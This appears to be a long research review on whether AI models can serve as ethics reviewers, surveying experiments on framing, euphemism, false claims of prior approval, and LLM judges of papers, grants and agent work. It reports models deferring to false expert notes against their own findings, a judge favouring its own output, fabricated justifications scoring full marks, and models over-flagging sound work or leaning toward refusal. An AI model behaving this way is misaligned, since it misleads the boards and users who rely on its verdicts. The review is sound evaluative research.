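| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the flips from surface edits as mostly noise. That fits the averages, but trivial edits flipped GPT-4.1's verdicts at almost twice the rate of its noise floor. The noise floor also overstates the noise in this comparison, because it counts a post if any of three readings differs from the others, while a flip depends on only one new verdict. Trivial edits may therefore have had a small real effect on the other models too.

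Changes of point of view had a much larger effect. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally informative. But the original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite changed little except the slang. For example, the title "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Yet the first-person rewrite still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person one.

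The answer labels also changed. For the original posts, the models chose from the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole". For the rewrites, they chose from neutral labels, such as "in the wrong", and the instructions no longer mentioned Reddit. The narrator's perspective may therefore explain little more than the six-point gap between the two versions, and the new labels and the lack of any mention of Reddit may explain much of the rest. Either way, the verdicts depended heavily on something other than what the people in the story had done.

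### Checking that the facts stayed the same

A flip is evidence of a framing effect only if the rewrite didn't change the facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried to ensure this through their instructions to Gemini. For the persuasive sentences, these included "Do not change any events, actions, or outcomes". Two people then checked 100 of the rewritten posts, answering five yes/no questions about each, including whether the core conflict was intact and whether anything had changed that shouldn't have.

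Both checkers found the core conflict intact in all 100 posts. They agreed much less about unintended changes, which one saw in 19 posts and the other in 8. They gave the same answer for 75 posts, which means they both saw a change in only one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say the disagreements were over minor matters, such as shifts in tone or awkwardly placed sentences. These results are reassuring about the events in the stories but less so about tone, which a study of framing needs to control.

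A similar check on protocols would be harder. Most people can tell whether two versions describe the same family quarrel, but someone who doesn't know the medicine might not realize that "analgesic deferral" and "opioid-sparing analgesia" describe very different treatments.

### When self-defence backfires

In the persuasive rewrites meant to clear the narrator, the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong, reported that everyone agreed, or said that the other person always behaved badly. In those meant to incriminate the narrator, the narrator expressed guilt, reported criticism from others, or admitted that this had happened before.

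The incriminating sentences raised the share of verdicts against the narrator, as intended. Reported criticism had the largest effect, at 4.3 percentage points. Self-justification backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points. In one post, a man wonders whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models at first said nobody was at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

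The three kinds of exonerating sentence together moved 1,404 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 938 towards clearing them. This may be partly because the models had initially cleared most narrators, so more verdicts could move towards blame than away from it.

The self-justifying rewrites added confidence, but they often removed regret or self-doubt too. One cut the question that showed the self-doubt of the man with the tea, and another deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". The models may have been reacting more to the missing regret than to the added confidence. If they were reacting to the confidence, that would be good for ethics review, since an investigator who insists that her study is safe might only make the reviewer suspicious. But the confident version of the pain study adds an assurance and removes nothing, so it might not provoke the same reaction.

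Reddit is also an unusual setting. People go to this forum to ask whether they were wrong, so a narrator who already knows the answer seems defensive, whereas an ethics board expects investigators to say that their studies are safe. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that the models' reactions to self-criticism and self-defence may be specific to this kind of story.

"Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" comes closest of the six sentences to claiming a precedent. It flipped 9.1% of verdicts, the lowest rate of any and close to the noise floor. The endorsements placed right next to the question in Kim and Flanigan's experiment were far more effective. A claim of earlier approval may therefore be less dangerous in the middle of a long protocol than in a covering note.

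### The answer format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for verdicts on 1,200 original and rewritten posts. Requiring the models to explain before giving a verdict, instead of after, changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Across the whole sample, the structured formats agreed on only 67.6% of verdicts.

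Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format matters more than anything in the story. Their comparison probably exaggerates this, because they balanced the 1,200 posts across four verdicts. The verdicts that flip most easily, "both" and "neither", therefore make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full collection. Still, a change of format adds no moral information, so even a much lower rate of flipped verdicts would be a problem for a board. If one coordinator asks for a verdict first and another asks for reasons first, two equally good studies could get different results.

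The largest change came when the models received only the story, with no request for a judgement. Verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and in about a fifth of cases the models gave no verdict. They mostly offered support and practical advice. Another model inferred the verdicts from these free-form answers. It agreed with human raters on only about half of a sample when there were five possible verdicts, but was much more reliable on whether the narrator was to blame. An investigator who pastes her draft into a chat window without asking for anything in particular may get similar support, and could mistake the lack of criticism for a favourable review.

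Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, did little better, flipping 19.4% of their verdicts on the same sample. When models rechecked their conclusions in all three formats, their verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. The rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement. Different models tended to recheck the same cases, which suggests that those cases were the hard ones.

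### Emotion and context added to the same act

A euphemism changes the emotional tone of a description, so experiments on emotion are relevant. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to descriptions of acts without changing the acts. For example, "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy…" in one version and "Feeling remorse, I am buying…" in another. Seven models rated 4,678 morally contested situations from 1 (a clear violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

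The models usually rated acts as more acceptable with a positive emotion and less acceptable with a negative one, but the size of the effect varied greatly. Ratings by Qwen-3-8B, a small model, rose by 1.21 points on average with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24, and Gemini-3-Flash's fell slightly in both cases.

These averages make GPT-5.1 look steadier than it was, because rises and falls cancel out. The standard deviation of its changes was about 0.8 points, so individual ratings often moved by much more than the average. A board that tests a reviewer should look at individual changes as well as the mean, because an investigator cares about the verdict on her own study.

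Saim and Jiang also used sets of four similar claims, two reasonable and two not. For instance, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary, but not because "I cheated on him". The reasonable claims should still be rated higher after the same emotion is added to all four. With a negative emotion, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims higher in 20% of the sets. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, the rate was 3% or 4%, whether the emotion was positive or negative.

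Unlike most negative emotions, remorse made acts more acceptable. This seems to conflict with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that guilt increased blame, but their narrators often admitted fault ("I feel like I messed up here"), whereas someone can express remorse about an act without saying it was wrong. An investigator is more likely to write something like "We regret that some discomfort is unavoidable", which admits no wrongdoing and might make a reviewer more lenient.

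Four people judged 100 of the situations, and they didn't follow the models' pattern. Their average rating rose slightly with both positive and negative emotions. Saim and Jiang take this as a sign that models don't match human judgement. Four people are too few to establish that, especially as they disagreed. Negative emotions lowered one rater's average by 0.26 points and raised another's by 0.85.

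Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save hostages. They then changed each dilemma in one of three ways, where the change fit: they stated the benefit of breaking the rule ("to prevent greater loss of life"), described the victims' suffering vividly ("terrified screams"), or replaced strangers with "your family". Each model answered every version 60 times, with the question form and option order varied so that quirks of format largely averaged out.

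Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect on the models. But among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas, it had the smallest effect (8 points), and the addition about family had the largest (12 points).

These shifts are not clearly mistakes. Sauter and Schirmer chose the additions because they are morally relevant, and a threat to one's family is different from a threat to strangers. The statement of benefits is closer to framing, since it states a gain already present in the dilemma. Investigators often write such statements. Adding "so that future patients need not suffer" to the pain study's protocol would tell the reviewer almost nothing new, but these results suggest that it might make the reviewer more willing to accept the harm.

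The models that followed rules most strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a board can't assume that a reviewer tough on plainly written protocols will resist persuasive ones. But newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors.

### Questions that favour "no"

The wording of the board's question can matter as much as the wording of the protocol. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then repeated the comparison with two more groups, of 474 and 491 people. The models in the first comparison were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

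Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so reversing the question could reverse their advice. People did not show this bias. A board might get "no" from such a model both when it asks "Should this study go ahead?" and when it asks "Should we stop this study?"

The models also showed omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, even when acting would do more good. People have this bias too, but it was stronger in the models. It could make an AI reviewer refuse too often, if the reviewer treats refusal as the inactive choice. It could also make the reviewer too lenient about the pain study, where the harm comes from not giving a drug. The reviewer might judge this less severely than an injection that causes the same pain for the same four hours, and the word "deferral" makes the study sound even more passive. Cheung and colleagues tested neither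 possibility, since their models gave advice on dilemmas rather than reviewing plans.

Both biases seem to come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan reports that they were strong in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but absent from the same model before that training. They were also absent from Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

Other work questions whether the preference for "no" has anything to do with morality. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) attributes it to the form of the question, and Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. The first of these papers describes such effects with a simple formula:

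P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

P is the probability of a given answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. We can read θ as the model's leaning in the dilemma apart from the framing. The framing shifts this leaning up or down by m, and s determines how sharply P depends on the shifted value.

Suppose that m and s are both 1. If the model has no leaning (θ = 0), it gives the answer 73% of the time under one framing and 27% under the other, so its usual verdict reverses. If it leans strongly toward that answer (θ = 3), an equally strong framing effect produces figures of 98% and 88%, so its usual verdict stays the same.

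Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results fit this pattern. Rewriting a post flipped 54% of verdicts that no one was at fault and 51% of verdicts that everyone was, but only 9% of verdicts against the other person. These figures can't all be exact, because together they imply a higher overall flip rate than the paper's 12.4%, but the differences between them are large. Models also changed their verdicts more often on posts where their verdict had varied between readings of the original.

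So framing is more likely to change the verdict on a borderline study than on one as bad as the pain study, but verdicts on clear cases can also change. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant text with a negative tone to moral dilemmas with low ambiguity. In the worst case, this made models over 30% less likely on average to choose the option that followed the moral rule. The largest drop relative to neutral irrelevant text was a little over 10%, which suggests that much of the effect came from the distraction rather than the tone. This may matter for ethics review because a protocol contains many pages unrelated to its main ethical problem.

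### Changes of meaning that models missed

Besides reacting to irrelevant wording, models may miss small changes of wording that matter a great deal. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in each so that it described a very different act. Each of 374 people rated either the original or the changed acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

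| Original act | Change | People: before → after | GPT-4o-mini: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | "shame" to "shave" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" to "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Paid off debts before buying things for themselves | "things for themselves" to "food for their children" | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
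| Left their children alone in a car for two hours on a hot day | "hours" to "seconds" | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | "stray cats" to "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. The model's ratings before and after the text was changed were almost perfectly correlated (0.99, compared with 0.54 for people). Llama-3.1-70B's ratings changed by 1.18 points on average and Centaur's by 1.25, both closer to the average change for people. Schröder and colleagues argue that the models responded to how similar the text looked rather than to what it meant.

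The example with the rats shows that even GPT-4o-mini did not ignore every change. Schröder and colleagues also expected the models to fail and chose the items themselves. Some items are very odd, such as one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. The models are also old, and current ones would probably notice more of the changes. But such mistakes would be serious in ethics review, where a study's acceptability can depend on one number or short clause. A reviewer that barely distinguishes two seconds from two hours might also give little weight to the sentence that offers patients rescue medication.

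This result also changes how we should interpret the low flip rate for surface edits. A model that was insensitive to most small changes would do very well on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits, because those changes didn't matter, but it would fail Schröder and colleagues' test.

### What follows for euphemism

We found only one experiment that replaced euphemisms with plain terms. It is old, and it measured tone instead of moral judgement. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022) replaced euphemisms such as "low-income" with their literal meanings and scored the sentences with a small language model trained on tweets. The plain versions scored as noticeably more negative and more offensive, so even a simple model can rate euphemisms as milder than plain terms.

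*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports a weak link between how much models' arguments about moral dilemmas focused on harm and lower ratings of acceptability. The correlations were between −0.16 and −0.19, so a focus on harm accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ratings. The disapproval may also come first, since a model that disapproves of an act has more reason to mention the harm. The concreteness of the wording was almost unrelated to the ratings, although it varied little between arguments.

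Euphemism should push an AI reviewer towards approval if it makes a description milder and a milder tone makes acts seem more acceptable. Saim and Jiang's results suggest that tone alone would have a large effect on small models and a slight effect, on average, on recent ones such as GPT-5.1. The effect would matter most for borderline studies. Both assumptions are uncertain, however, because feeling joy about an act differs from giving it a softer name.

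A euphemism can also work by making the harm harder to recognize, even if its tone has no effect. The experiments on emotion and context didn't test this, because every version stated the act plainly. A reader who sees "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet" knows what the parent did. But given "analgesic deferral", even a capable model might not spell out the pain the patients will feel unless someone asks.

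The Reddit stories also describe quarrels that have already happened, and the model only has to divide the blame between the people involved. A protocol describes a plan, and a board judges it against written criteria, which might make the verdict steadier than one on a family argument. But a protocol's technical prose also makes a euphemism harder to notice, because "deferral" looks like an ordinary clinical term there.

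## Experiments on models that review research papers, methods and grants

Reviewing a research paper or grant proposal is close to ethics review, because the model reads a long document by someone who wants a good verdict and decides whether the work meets a standard. Experiments on this kind of review by several groups seem to conflict. In one experiment, users who expressed confidence almost never got the model to pass a flawed study. In others, a single false sentence or light rewording changed the model's judgement.

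### Flawed methods and their corrected twins

Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, report the most reassuring result. They submitted the preprint to a medical journal in August 2026, and it has not yet passed peer review. They prepared ten excerpts from the methods sections of clinical studies, each with one major flaw, and a corrected version of each. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed all 20 excerpts under seven framings of the request and three stated levels of user expertise. Five repeats of each combination produced 4,200 responses.

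The models endorsed a flawed excerpt as sound in only 3 of 2,100 responses, all from OpenAI models. The researchers had expected the models to wrongly reassure users, and to do so more often when users sounded confident. In a smaller test of the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, none of the 40 responses endorsed a flawed excerpt.

The models made far more mistakes on the corrected excerpts than on the flawed ones. Anthropic's models recommended major revision of a sound excerpt in 14.5% of responses, and OpenAI's did so in 48.8%. The consumer products wrongly flagged sound excerpts even more often, so a board that tests a model through an API can't assume that its members will get the same verdicts in a chat window.

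The sound twins let us check whether the models simply objected to everything, which wasn't possible in Grohmann's test of EthicAlly. OpenAI's good record on the flawed excerpts may be partly due to its readiness to object. That can't explain Anthropic's record, because its responses called for major revision of only about 15% of the sound excerpts and endorsed none of the flawed ones. Its responses must have depended on the flaws.

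Expressing confidence may even have backfired. Compared with neutral wording, the odds of over-flagging were 2.74 times as high when the user expressed high confidence and 1.81 times as high under pressure from authority. At those ratios, a model that over-flagged 30% of sound excerpts under neutral wording would over-flag about 54% when the user expressed high confidence and 44% under pressure from authority. Similarly, the Reddit narrators' self-justification made models blame them more.

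But the evidence for a backlash is weak. A test of all the framings together found no significant effect (p = 0.26), and the plausible range for the confidence ratio runs from 1.05 to 7.14. Even if no framing mattered, six separate comparisons with the neutral version would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one "significant" result. It is safer to conclude that confidence didn't win approval than that it backfired.

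The result may also not extend far beyond obvious flaws. Each flawed excerpt contained one major defect, which the researchers had specified in advance, and a structured request told the model to review the methods. An investigator's confidence doesn't change whether a control group is missing. Ethics boards face defects like this too, but they also have to judge whether the knowledge gained would justify the participants' discomfort, which the text can't settle in the same way. The 2,100 responses on flawed work also cover only ten flaws.

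Furtmann and Gerard counted false reassurance only when a model endorsed a flawed excerpt as sound, so they would apparently have recorded no error when a model asked for minor changes to a badly flawed study.

### A false report of an earlier check

The closest parallel to claimed precedent comes from software, where developers increasingly use one model to judge whether another, working as an agent, has completed a task such as migrating a database or fixing a bug. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false report of an earlier check could mislead such a judge. The judges could read the full record of the agent's work and use tools to inspect the result, such as by querying the database. The researchers used automatic checks to determine the correct verdict.

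Each judge assessed each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a sentence to the judge's standing instructions saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The judge assessed the task three more times with this sentence in place. The verdict attributed to the expert was therefore correct only when the judge's had been wrong. The table combines the counts from five sets of tasks.

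| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% (287 of 747) | 65% (150 of 232) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% (196 of 691) | 42% (120 of 289) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% (169 of 707) | 46% (126 of 273) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% (78 of 731) | 33% (81 of 247) |

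Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge but also the easiest to mislead. Its accuracy would have fallen from 76.3% to 47.0% if every note had pointed away from the truth. Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to mislead. However, it had produced the work in two of the five sets, and Brown and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own output, so its resistance may not have come only from greater independence.

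All four judges followed true notes more often than false ones, whereas the models Kim and Flanigan tested on moral questions followed both about equally. Being able to check the facts probably helped the judges. But a judge's wrong verdicts also tend to be on harder tasks, where it may change its verdict more readily whatever the note says. When Brown and colleagues had other models classify the corrections, only about a third came from a decisive new check. In 29%, the judge adopted the note's correct verdict without gathering new evidence.

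The direction of the false claim matters for ethics review because an investigator would report approvals and never refusals. False claims that the work had passed overturned 12% to 28% of correct failing verdicts, depending on the judge. False claims of failure were more effective in four of the five sets of tasks. In one set, which involved checking web research, they overturned 53% of correct verdicts, compared with 14% for false claims of success. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong condemnation moved models more than strong approval did.

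The exception was a set of software repairs, where false claims of success overturned 36% of correct verdicts and false claims of failure only 21%. Brown and colleagues note that the agents in this set had usually run tests that passed, and believed they had succeeded. They suggest that a judge who sees a passing test is hard to persuade that the repair failed. Passing tests might also make it easier to persuade a judge that a failed repair succeeded, because the false claim agrees with evidence already in the record. A study protocol is similar, since the investigator supplies nearly all the evidence that her study is safe.

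### Who makes the claim, how firmly and where

Brown and colleagues also varied the note one property at a time, using only Sonnet 4.6. The judge saw failed work and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error it contained, while the note claimed that all of them were present. The researchers measured the share of previously unmarked kinds that the judge now marked, so 100% would mean that it accepted the note completely. They had no independent answer for whether each kind of error was present, so these figures measure how far the note moved the judge, not how often the judge was wrong.

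The shift was 80% when the claim was attributed to a domain expert, 62% when it had no source, 54% when it was attributed to an automated checker, and 38% when it was attributed to an earlier AI judge. In a separate comparison, "definitely" produced a shift of 62% and "possibly" 22%. Asking the judge to verify the errors had much less effect than asserting that they were there. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as little effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

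"Approved at three universities" has most of the properties that made these notes effective. It states a fact, sounds certain and invokes people with authority. Less certain wording, such as "we understand that similar work may have gone ahead elsewhere", would probably influence a reviewer less. Certainty made the claim more effective here, as in AISI's experiment but not in Zhou and colleagues', perhaps because a confident report of someone else's check sounds plausible.

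The note also had roughly half as much effect in the middle of the agent's record as in the standing instructions or a final message from the user. A claim of precedent inside a protocol should therefore have less effect than the headline figures suggest, unless a coordinator copies it into the request to the model.

A note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work and thought it might be incomplete overturned 11% of correct verdicts, averaged across judges and sets of tasks. The expert's note overturned 31% on average. Some of the 11% may be noise, because the majority verdict from three readings can change when the readings are repeated.

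In 67% of Claude Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Claude Opus's, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then set it aside. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached the new database and that the work met the requirements, but still marked the work as failed, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented a reason to agree with the note.

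A board member who read the Claude judge's reasons could catch this mistake, because the reasons contradict the verdict. With Kim and Flanigan's moral questions, the failure was harder to see, because the endorsement shaped the argument itself. An AI ethics reviewer might record that adolescents will go without pain relief and then defer to the three universities, or it might start to describe four hours of pain as a tolerable discomfort.

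Brown and colleagues say the note has no bearing on the correct verdict, but the judge had no way to establish that. Without a note, each of the four judges was wrong on at least 23% of the tasks, so a confident expert's opinion deserves some weight when the evidence is unclear, though almost none once the judge has counted the 200 records. The note also came from whoever set up the judge, who had no obvious reason to mislead it. An investigator does have such a reason, and the experiment doesn't show whether models would give her claim less weight because of it.

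Brown and colleagues warned Sonnet that any earlier review might be unreliable and told it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. In this test, harmful flips fell from 18% to 5% and helpful ones from 30% to 12%. Sonnet became more selective, as models did on factual questions when Kim and Flanigan told them to be independent. Brown and colleagues caution that they wrote the warning knowing exactly what kind of false claim Sonnet would face.

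### Invented justifications

An older experiment shows what can happen when a model takes an author's explanation at face value. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to answer a 15-item checklist and justify each answer. Several items concern ethics, including whether the research follows the conference's code of ethics, whether authors have taken precautions against misuse, and whether an ethics board approved any research on people. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant based on GPT-4 that compared these answers with each submitted paper. Authors tried it on 234 submissions.

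The researchers then tested whether authors could manipulate the assistant's scores. They had GPT-4o rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. Scores rose on nearly every item. Some of the new justifications were fabricated, such as a description of hardware that the paper never mentioned and a placeholder link to a code repository that didn't exist. The assistant gave these full marks, although it had the paper and could have checked the hardware description against it.

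The same assistant was very strict with honest authors. It asked for improvements on at least 8 of the 15 items in every submission, and excessive strictness was one of the most common complaints. A reviewer can evidently be both too harsh and too trusting. This matters for interpreting Furtmann and Gerard's results, because a model that often over-flags may still accept a false but specific reassurance.

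When the assistant scored the same paper repeatedly, its scores on the code of ethics item varied about as much as they did between different papers. That wasn't true of any other item. A board that used such scores would have trouble telling whether a difference between two studies' scores was real or due to chance.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later researchers have used more controlled tests. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compared automatic reviews of papers with reviews of versions whose logic the researchers had damaged. The automatic reviewers failed to detect the faulty logic. Newer models would probably notice more such faults, and might catch an invented computer that the paper doesn't mention. But even a better model can't tell from a protocol whether the hospital has a nurse free to check each patient every fifteen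 minutes.

### Polished papers and candid ones

Wording alone can also raise a paper's score. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a machine-learning conference in which a version of DeepSeek-R1 played all the reviewers. They had a model rephrase human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content. After it had rephrased 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10. The threshold for acceptance was 6, so such a small gain could get a borderline paper accepted but would seldom be enough for a bad one.

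The simulation also included papers written entirely by a model. To save time, the researchers had that model predict the results of its experiments instead of running them. The simulated reviewers accepted 78% of these papers and 49% of the human ones. When people compared the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in score, they preferred the human paper in 57% of their judgements and the model's in 33%. The higher acceptance rate for papers with predicted results suggests that the simulated reviewers gave considerable credit for claims they couldn't check.

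Framing may affect how these reviewers treat discussions of risk. Human-written papers tended to score lower when their abstracts contained more negative keywords, such as those about bias or attacks. Papers written by the model discussed the same kinds of topic in a positive tone, and their scores rose with the number of negative keywords. Li and colleagues conclude that negative framing lowers a paper's score and positive framing raises it, but the evidence is only correlational, and the two groups of papers differed in many other ways.

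If the pattern extended to protocols, it would penalise investigators who are frank about risks, the ones a board most wants to encourage. An investigator who wrote that "patients may suffer severe pain" could do worse than one who wrote about "a robust approach to managing discomfort". An AI ethics reviewer is also instructed to look for risks, so it might penalise candour because a frank statement makes the risk easier to see.

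Li and colleagues also had a model revise low-scoring papers in response to the reviews. The average score of 35 human-written papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02. In the model-written papers, human annotators found improvement on 81 of the 174 issues that rewriting could fix. The higher scores were therefore partly deserved, but some of the increase may have been luck, since papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher on a second reading even if nobody changes them. An investigator who keeps resubmitting a protocol to a screening tool could also get a better result by chance, and she might credit her edits for it.

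### What reviewers fail to miss in a grant proposal

Like a protocol and unlike a finished paper, a grant proposal describes work that hasn't happened yet. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, could detect defects planted in six proposals to a British research funder or in the funder's call for proposals. The 42 kinds of defect included inflated budgets, missing key staff and deleted background facts. Across all the methods of review, the model detected 21.2% of the defects.

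The model was best at detecting mismatches between the proposal and the call, finding 41% of them. It detected only about 6% of clarity defects, such as vague descriptions of methods and unexplained acronyms. Thorne and colleagues suggest that language models learn to resolve ambiguity from context instead of questioning it. This is usually useful, but it could lead an AI ethics reviewer to interpret a euphemism as something harmless.

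The model was better at detecting defects when it read the proposal in sections, scoring 0.29 out of 1 compared with 0.17 when it read the whole proposal at once. Its scores were also more consistent across repeated reviews. A panel of five simulated reviewers with different personalities, including an ethics assessor, did no better than a single reading and cost much more. These figures come from one small model and six proposals from one university, so stronger models may well do better. The experiment tested whether the model noticed defects, but nobody tried to persuade it to ignore them.

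### Why the results diverge

Furtmann and Gerard's models resisted pressure almost perfectly, while many of Brown and colleagues' judges gave in to it. One reason may be that the kinds of pressure differed. A user who expresses confidence in a study adds no information about it, but a user who says an expert has checked it claims to add some. Models may have learned to discount the first kind of statement more than the second. If so, "Approved at three universities" would be more dangerous in a protocol than "This procedure is clearly safe", even though a reviewer can verify neither.

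The clarity of the flaw probably matters too. Brown and colleagues describe an agent that had to supply links to its sources but named one web page in a footnote without giving its address. The judge accepted the footnote as close enough and passed the work when there was no false note, but treated the same footnote as a failure when the note was included. The facts were the same both times, but the standard was open to interpretation, and the note changed how the judge interpreted it. The Common Rule's requirement that risks be "reasonable" is much more open to interpretation than a requirement to supply links.

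Access to the relevant facts also helps the reviewer, but it isn't enough. In one set of tasks, Qwen3-235B could query the databases, and false notes still overturned 36 of its 47 correct verdicts. Brown and colleagues suspect that judges resist better when the result is easy to verify, though they didn't measure this directly. A reviewer of protocols is in a worse position than any of their judges, because most of what it reads is a promise about what researchers will do.

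The request affects what a model finds. Goldberg and colleagues describe earlier tests in which Liu and Shah, and later Shah alone, planted errors in papers and asked GPT-4 to look for them. It found the errors in more than half of a set of short papers. Among three full-length papers, it found the error consistently in one, occasionally in another and never in the third. Furtmann and Gerard also used short excerpts and a structured request, whereas the automatic reviewers that missed faulty logic were asked to write a general review of a whole paper. Liu and Shah also gave GPT-4 ten pairs of abstracts and deliberately varied the language. One abstract in each pair described clearly stronger results, but GPT-4 picked it no more often than it would have by chance.

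The verdicts a model is allowed to give can also hide a bias. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor deciding whether to share papers, data or a CV with other researchers. In a pilot, each model received one request at a time and approved all of them, wherever the requester came from. The researchers then made the models choose between two people from different countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o chose the person from the Global South, a group of mostly poorer countries, in 75% to 87% of cases. Two small open models did so in 15% and 30% of cases.

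An ethics review could conceal preferences in the same way, although judging a study is different from sharing a paper. A model that rejects every version of the pain study might still find the one with three earlier approvals less objectionable. This wouldn't show in its verdicts until the researcher added rescue medication and regular checks. The model would then have to decide whether those safeguards were enough, and the three approvals could lead it to approve the study.

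## How human ethics boards respond to framing

A model that is swayed by a claimed precedent is a flawed reviewer, but it may be no worse than the board it would assist, because people also respond to features of a proposal that shouldn't affect the verdict. Searches up to October 2026 found no study that gave the same framed protocols to both boards and models, so any comparison is indirect. The evidence on boards comes from one old experiment, a study that many boards reviewed at once, and researchers' and board members' accounts of how meetings work.

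### Equal treatment, different politics

In the central experiment, Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985, *Human subjects review, personal values, and the regulation of social science research*) submitted research proposals to about 150 university boards. The proposals all treated participants the same way, but some were politically sensitive, such as those that hypothesized discrimination against ethnic minorities or "reverse discrimination" against white men. The boards were about twice as likely to reject sensitive proposals as neutral ones, and the main reason they gave was the political impact the findings might have. They approved the reverse-discrimination proposals less often than those about discrimination against minorities.

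Under the Common Rule, boards should not count a study's possible effects on public policy among its risks, so most of these boards gave a reason they should not have used. A board could have defended its decision by arguing that the answer to one question was worth more than the answer to the other, since boards are supposed to consider the importance of the knowledge.

The experiment shows that boards can refuse a study because of its topic. It doesn't show that they would approve the pain study if the investigator called it a "brief analgesic deferral", because Ceci and colleagues varied the topic of the research but not the use of confidence, euphemism or precedent. Their result does suggest a motive for euphemism. An investigator who expects a hostile reaction to "reverse discrimination" could write that she is studying "how employers choose between applicants". She would have less reason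 to be vague if the board judged topics fairly.

Boards may have changed a good deal in the forty years since the original experiment. Ceci returned to the idea thirty years later with Wendy Williams in *The psychology of psychology* (2015), but only as a thought experiment. They considered whether boards, funders and journal reviewers would decide differently if the same work were described in terms that highlighted opposite values. Their example is a study of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans. In one version, parents' education and income account for most of the gap, and in the other for only about a third. The methods are identical, so reviewers should rate both versions equally.

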